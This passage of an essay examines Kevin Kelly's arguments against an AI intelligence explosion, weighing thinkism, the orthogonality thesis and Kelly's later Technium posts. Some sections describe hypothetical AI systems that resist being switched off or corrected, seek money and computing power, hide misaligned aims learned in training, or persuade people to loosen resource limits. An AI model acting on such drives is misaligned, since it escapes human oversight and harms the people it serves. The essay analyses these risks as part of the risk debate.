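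Time horizons also cover only part of intellectual work. METR warns that most jobs are messier than its tasks and that agents do worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, horizons estimated from Epoch's index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The comparison is a strong reason not to take "a week's work" literally, though it applies more to forecasts based on METR's measurements than to the measurements themselves.

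Kelly also argued that if an explosion did happen, it would be "Cambrian", producing many new kinds of mind rather than more powerful ones. The last few years look more like a rise in power, because the same general models have improved on most tasks at the same time. The blogger conceded that exponential growth lacked evidence, but replied that linear or irregular growth could still become too fast for people to follow, even if it took years instead of weeks.

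### Thinkism and the ten-million-fold mind

Kelly's fifth claim, his case against thinkism, has held up better. He argues that no one can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every published paper, because the data needed don't exist yet. Experimenters have to produce them, and the speed of a cell's metabolism limits how fast they can do so. He thinks even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise need data from a collider.

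Kelly anticipates the reply that an AI could run its experiments in simulation. He answers that a simulation runs faster than reality only because it leaves something out, so someone has to check it against the real thing, which takes calendar time. If programmers put all the detail back in, the simulation will run slower than reality. This is a good argument about complete simulations, but many useful ones need very little detail. Astronomers can instantly compute where a planet will be in a century because nearly everything about the planet is irrelevant to its orbit. Biologists know far less about which details of a cell they can ignore, and finding out takes experiments.

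Anissimov was media director of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of self-improving AI. The institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) confirms that he had published *Think Twice* by then. The 2013 text is a repost. Anissimov imagines a mind running ten million times as fast as a human one, for which a century of thought would take about five minutes, and finds it absurd that such a speed-up would have a negligible effect on science. Kelly never said the effect would be negligible. In the original post on The Technium, he hoped discovery would be "significantly accelerated" and denied only that results would come within a day or a year.

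A little arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction *f* of the time a research project needs and experiments take up the rest. If thinking becomes *s* times faster and the experiments stay the same, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If thinking took half the project's time and speeds up by a factor *s* of ten million, the project goes just under twice as fast. If thinking took 90 percent of the time, the project goes just under ten times as fast. Making the mind even faster changes almost nothing, so the time spent on experiments determines how fast the project can go.

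Anissimov accepts that experiments are necessary but argues that a superintelligence could shorten them by running them faster, running many at once, making them smaller and choosing better ones. One laboratory machine already tested 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A higher intelligence might also learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. In the even split above, a hundredfold cut in experimental time would raise the overall speed-up from two to about 200. But Anissimov gives no evidence for a saving of that size. Running experiments side by side also doesn't help when each depends on the result of the last, or when the effect takes years to appear, as with a drug meant to lengthen life.

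Anissimov also gives historical examples. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded one flew in 1783. Craftsmen had been making lenses for some two thousand years before anyone saw a cell through a microscope. What was missing in such cases may have been an idea, though it is easy in hindsight to underrate money, demand and workmanship, as Anissimov admits about the complex gears of the ancient Greeks. The examples do show that the converse of Kelly's point also holds, because data and materials can go unused for centuries when nobody has thought of what to do with them.

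All of Kelly's examples come from the experimental sciences. Something close to thinkism works in mathematics, which doesn't depend on physical experiments. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions with a common border match, using a computer to check more than a thousand cases. Mathematicians test ideas by more reasoning or calculation, so *f* in the formula above is close to one, and a faster mind speeds up nearly the whole project.

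### AI that improves AI

Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on how much AI research is like mathematics, which can advance by reasoning alone, and how much it is like biology, which needs experiments. Kelly thinks it is more like biology. He writes that inventing new minds takes experiments, data, trial and error and "weird lines of questioning" as well as intelligence. Training a large model is an experiment that uses scarce computing power, although researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, as they often do in biology.

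There is some evidence that AI already speeds up its own development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a heavily redacted METR study suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That would be a large effect, but a one-off doubling only halves the wait for each new model. An intelligence explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing from one model to the next.

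In its November update, METR tested the judgment that this would take by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Its researchers considered none of them useful. Developers can train models on coding and maths by rewarding answers that a computer has checked, but it may take months to find out that a research direction is good. As long as that is true, AI research will still involve some of the waiting that Kelly described.

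## Whether alien minds are dangerous, and what Kelly says now

Kelly closed the 2017 essay by admitting that he might be wrong. He wrote that people could one day discover a universal measure of intelligence, or discover that intelligence has no limit. He put the chance of some kind of AI singularity at "greater than zero", though he thought the evidence made it highly unlikely. He called superhuman AI a remote threat to human existence, but one worth considering. He also agreed with OpenAI and other worried people that engineers should build friendly AIs and work out how to give them values that match human ones.

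But Kelly did not think this risk should guide policy. He compared it to an asteroid strike, which would be catastrophic and also has a probability above zero. That is a reason to support the B612 Foundation, which works to protect the Earth from asteroids, but nobody bases climate policy or city planning on it.

Some readers thought Kelly was saying that superhuman AI is impossible. Boing Boing's discussion thread about the essay, *Kevin Kelly*, has "'superhuman' AI is bullshit" in its title, and one commenter wondered which ability Kelly thought a machine could never have. Kelly named no such ability and denied only that one machine would exceed people at everything. Long Now's summary was more accurate because it presented the *inevitable* rise of superhuman AI as the myth. Still, Kelly invited the misreading by calling "smarter than humans" meaningless, which is also hard to reconcile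 with his giving superhuman AI a low probability.

The asteroid comparison has a more serious flaw. A city planner's decisions don't affect the chance of a strike, but any danger from AI would come from the technology that AI policy covers. A closer parallel would be a company that moves asteroids to mine them. The company should take the risk of a collision seriously in its safety rules, even if one were unlikely.

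### Why unfamiliar goals worry people

Kelly's five claims are all about what an AI could do, not what goals it would have. Another Boing Boing commenter joked that a superhuman AI might not even want to solve humanity's problems. People who work on AI risk hold a serious version of this view, that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Bostrom called this the *orthogonality thesis*, a name taken from geometry, where a point can move along one of two perpendicular axes without moving along the other.

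Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), explained the idea in his own answer to the 2015 Edge question. His colleague Rob Bensinger quoted the passage in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), which surveys the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers. The survey doesn't include Kelly's essay because he is neither.

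Yudkowsky separates an agent's beliefs from its preferences. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent has beliefs about how likely each outcome *o* is after each action *a*, and a utility function *U* that scores the outcomes. It picks the action with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Yudkowsky describes two futures. In one, many kinds of happy minds share an intergalactic civilization, and in the other, most available matter has become paperclips. Suppose plan A has a 90 percent chance of leading to the civilization, plan B has a 20 percent chance, and each otherwise leads to paperclips. An agent that scores the civilization 1 and paperclips 0 rates the plans at 0.9 and 0.2 and chooses A. An agent with the opposite scores rates them at 0.1 and 0.8 and chooses B. The two agents agree on every fact, and more intelligence would only make each better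 at getting what it prefers.

This shows that great ability and a terrible goal can go together, not that engineers are likely to combine them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, an adviser to MIRI, gave a reason to worry about a much wider range of goals. Most systems will be better able to achieve their goals if they avoid being switched off and acquire more money and computing power, so he expects them to do these things in harmful ways unless their designers build in human values. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the point about being switched off on Making Sense, the podcast hosted by Sam Harris, whom Kelly had listed in 2017 among those worried about AI: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." The AI researcher Joscha Bach had argued in 2015 that the human desire for survival and power comes from primate evolution and not from intelligence. Omohundro could accept this, because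 he argues that a machine would seek power only as a means to its other goals.

Some other Edge contributors thought intelligence would improve a machine's goals. Dirk Helbing expected intelligent machines to learn that cooperation and diversity are useful. Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that destructive acts are unintelligent because they are hard to undo and so reduce an agent's future options. Both arguments depend on circumstances. Cooperation is useful when the other side has something to offer, and an agent that wants only paperclips loses nothing it cares about by destroying alternatives to paperclips. For safety, Wissner-Gross still recommended designing machines to maximize humanity's freedom instead of their own.

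Yudkowsky does not object to alien minds as such. He writes that silicon-based intelligence should not serve the carbon-based kind forever, and his good future is full of "diverse, marvelously strange intelligences", much like the "galaxy of finite intelligences" that Kelly predicts. But Kelly expects engineers to produce this galaxy as they build more kinds of mind, while Yudkowsky thinks it may depend on someone giving the first sufficiently advanced AI the right goal.

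The worry has since focused more on how companies make AI. Yudkowsky and Soares set it out in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky told Harris that making a modern AI is a little like growing an organism, because programmers don't write each line knowing what it means. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares discussed the "alien drives" that might emerge from this process and the comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Training might likewise reward the right behaviour but produce a system with a different aim that shows up only in new circumstances.

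The comparison is good evidence that a selection process can miss its target, but weaker evidence about how far AI training will miss, because engineers can test and retrain a system, whereas evolution had no designer checking the results. Soares answers that nobody is close to being able to aim an AI in a way that would keep working as it became superintelligent.

### What Kelly would need to show

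Before 2017, Kelly had already replied in *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI* that people will reprogram AIs that don't perform to their satisfaction, and that AIs reprogramming themselves is the least likely of many scenarios. Human correction works only if people notice what is wrong and can still change it. Omohundro's argument is a reason to doubt that they could still change it, since a machine pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to avoid correction.

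The first condition can fail even without superintelligence. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan wrote for Edge that people imagine machines think like them because machines act like them. This makes it hard to know when a machine has moved on to problems it is bad at. Kelly calls alienness AI's chief asset, but it also makes AI's mistakes harder to foresee.

Thomas Dietterich's Edge essay could support Kelly's case better than Kelly's own reply does. Dietterich broke the intelligence explosion into four repeated steps: a system runs experiments, finds simplifying structures in the results, designs new computing methods, and gives those methods autonomy and resources. He thought only the fourth step was dangerous and that engineers could prevent it by limiting resources, as they do every day when they test new devices. He knew the objection that a devious system might persuade people to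 give it more resources, but thought it belonged more to science fiction than to engineering. His remedy requires every developer to keep the limits in place, even when a rival gains by loosening them.

Kelly might also argue that many different minds would keep one another in check. Tomaso Poggio made a related point in 2015. He saw intelligence as a set of solutions to independent problems, so he thought there was little reason to fear that a superhuman machine would suddenly appear. He still wanted constant monitoring of what the technologies could do in combination.

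Variety has a cost as well, because every new kind of mind is another chance to get the goals wrong. If each kind had a probability *p* of having dangerous goals, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* kinds had them would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each kind of mind independently has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one of 300 kinds is dangerous is about 95 percent, and Kelly expects "many hundreds" of kinds. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and most of these minds might be too narrow to do much harm. Still, the calculation shows why variety alone is not reassuring. Kelly would have to show that the other minds could restrain a dangerous one, and that they would do so for people's benefit.

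### How alien language models are

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who call AI "strange intelligence", begin with the philosopher Susan Schneider's distinction between superintelligence and "savant" AI. Savant AI is superhuman at restricted tasks and far below human ability at others. Language models fit neither description well, because their abilities are both broad and uneven.

Kelly has since offered an explanation of why LLMs are so humanlike. In *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, a June 2026 post on The Technium, he points out that a person can write a sentence with a grammar book but needs logic to write a paragraph and clear thinking to write an essay. Human writing therefore contains patterns of human thought, and a model that learns to continue that writing picks up some of them. The explanation is plausible, and it fits poorly with his 2017 claim about wet tissue.

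Fluent language can also make a model seem more human than it is. In The Technium's *Conscious or Not* (2026), Kelly quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who observed that nobody thinks the protein-structure program AlphaFold is conscious, although its architecture is similar in many ways to a language model's. People are used to finding intentions in sentences but not in folded proteins. Kelly replies that language is an ingredient of human consciousness, not just a sign of it, and he suspects that even AlphaFold has a sliver of some far-from-human consciousness. He admits that nobody knows how to detect consciousness, so neither view is easy to test.

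None of this settles whether a model's goals are humanlike. A model trained on human writing learns much about what people value, but that knowledge is part of its beliefs (*P* in the expected utility formula), not its preferences (*U*). A swindler also needs to know what people value in order to deceive them. Humanlike goals would not always be safe either, since many people want power over others.

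### Kelly's views since 2017

In November 2026, nine years after calling superhuman AI a myth, Kelly wrote with delight about music videos that AI agents make from scientific papers. Making them well takes knowledge of the science and skill in composing, writing lyrics, choreography and cinematography. He thought few humans could attempt it and called it "a job for a superhuman" in The Technium's *Slop Style*.

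In 2018, Kelly still held firmly to his 2017 position when Byron Reese interviewed him for Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Kevin Kelly*. He said that "smarter than human" has no meaning and compared the search for general intelligence to trying to make "a general purpose organism". He thought that all the impressive AI of the previous five years had mastered only one type of cognition, perception. He called fears about AI "misplaced". He expected 49 percent of its effects to be terrible and 51 percent to be good, and argued that a small surplus of good, compounded over many years, builds civilization.

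Reese objected that the split could as easily be 51 to 49 the other way. Kelly answered that the ratio had favoured progress for hundreds of years. He did not say how anyone had measured it, and past progress is poor evidence about extinction, because people can only look back on a history in which their species survived. Kelly also said he expected that people would sometimes decide they could not simply turn off an AI, because it had some degree of consciousness and agency. That would make it harder to keep his earlier promise to reprogram unsatisfactory AIs.

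Kelly then mostly repeated his belief in many minds. In The Technium's *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), written in November 2024, he insists on the plural "AIs" because no single AI runs the world. On 12 November 2025 he was a guest on the podcast Intelligent Machines, in TWiT's *Pregnant With 83 Digital Assistants* (2025). According to TWiT's *Are Artificial Intelligences "Alien Minds"?*, a machine-written summary reviewed by an editor, he again described AIs as alien and criticized thinkism, and he expected 99 percent of AI work to happen between AI agents, out of people's sight.

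Kelly's 2026 posts contain more new material. In The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), he divides intelligence into reasoning from knowledge, a sense of the physical world, and continuous learning. He writes that language models already greatly exceed humans in the first but have little of the second and almost none of the third. Because they lack continuous learning, an AI agent forgets a correction by the next conversation, while a less clever employee improves every day. He says the three modes together can make something like human intelligence, and AIs need the two missing ones before they can replace people. He thus treats humanlike intelligence as a set of parts that engineers could build in silicon, and he doesn't mention wet tissue.

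By August Kelly was no longer sure of his first claim. In The Technium's *Without a theory of intelligence*, he writes that nobody knows whether intelligence has one dimension or many. He thinks there is a good chance that "real alignment", meaning AI with the right core values and not just rules, will require a theory of intelligence that does not yet exist. Developers work by "unscientific trial and error", he writes, and without a theory they can't predict what AI will do. Soares would agree with much of that, but Kelly treats developing the theory as an exciting scientific project, not as a reason to stop.

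In *Swarm Intelligence*, which he posted on The Technium in October, Kelly describes the world he expects in 50 years. He pictures countless AIs of thousands of species, woven into the surroundings like the organisms of a coral reef, rather than "one huge AI in the sky." No company or government could control the whole swarm, and when it did harm there might be nobody to blame. Kelly expects it to include parasites, scams and hostile agents, and he calls sudden collapse a prime danger. Because nobody will understand every mechanism inside the swarm, he recommends managing it as a gardener would, with fences, permissions and constant intervention. This account of many minds is more careful than the one he gave in 2017, but less comforting, because people can't reprogram a swarm that nobody controls.

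In another post that month, *Most Improbable Agent of You*, Kelly says he would much rather have a billion AIs running the world than three or four. He estimates that the cost of a given AI capability halves every six or seven months, and that within about a decade an individual could afford to train a model like today's best. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of between about 145,000 and a million in ten years, so a training run that costs $100 million now would cost between roughly $100 and $700. Owners would not have to train their AIs to follow anyone's guidelines, which Kelly counts as an advantage. Such wide ownership would prevent a few companies from holding all the power, but it would also make Dietterich's limits on resources and autonomy nearly impossible to enforce.

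### A change of mind or of wording

Kelly does not mention the 2017 essay in any of these posts, either to withdraw it or to defend it. Some of the apparent reversals are only loose wording. He writes in *Most Improbable Agent of You* that the most reliable way to make AIs "smarter" is to make them bigger, but he already used "smarter" that way in *The Inevitable*. He calls language models "superhuman in their grasp of knowledge", which is much the same as what he said about search engines in 2017. He still suspects that making neural networks bigger will bring diminishing returns.

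Kelly has changed his mind about generality, or at least stopped defending his old view. In 2017 he predicted hundreds of new species of thinking, "none that will be general purpose". In 2026 he calls the leading models generalists, and the future swarm he describes includes "general purpose everyday AIs" that run the back offices of corporations. He complains that today's generalists produce work from "the middle of the mainstream", which recalls his comparison of a general mind to a Swiss-army knife. But he also supplies a counterexample, the music videos, which he considers superhuman because one system combines five skills that hardly any person has together. He finds the results amazing.

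His estimate of the danger has changed less. He now writes about it in more detail and regards alignment as an unsolved scientific problem, but he has given no new probability for the takeover he called highly unlikely in 2017. The later posts remove some of his grounds for that estimate, particularly his confidence that AIs would not be general-purpose and that intelligence has no single scale. They leave in place his argument that intelligence achieves little without experiments and his expectation that no single AI will be in charge.
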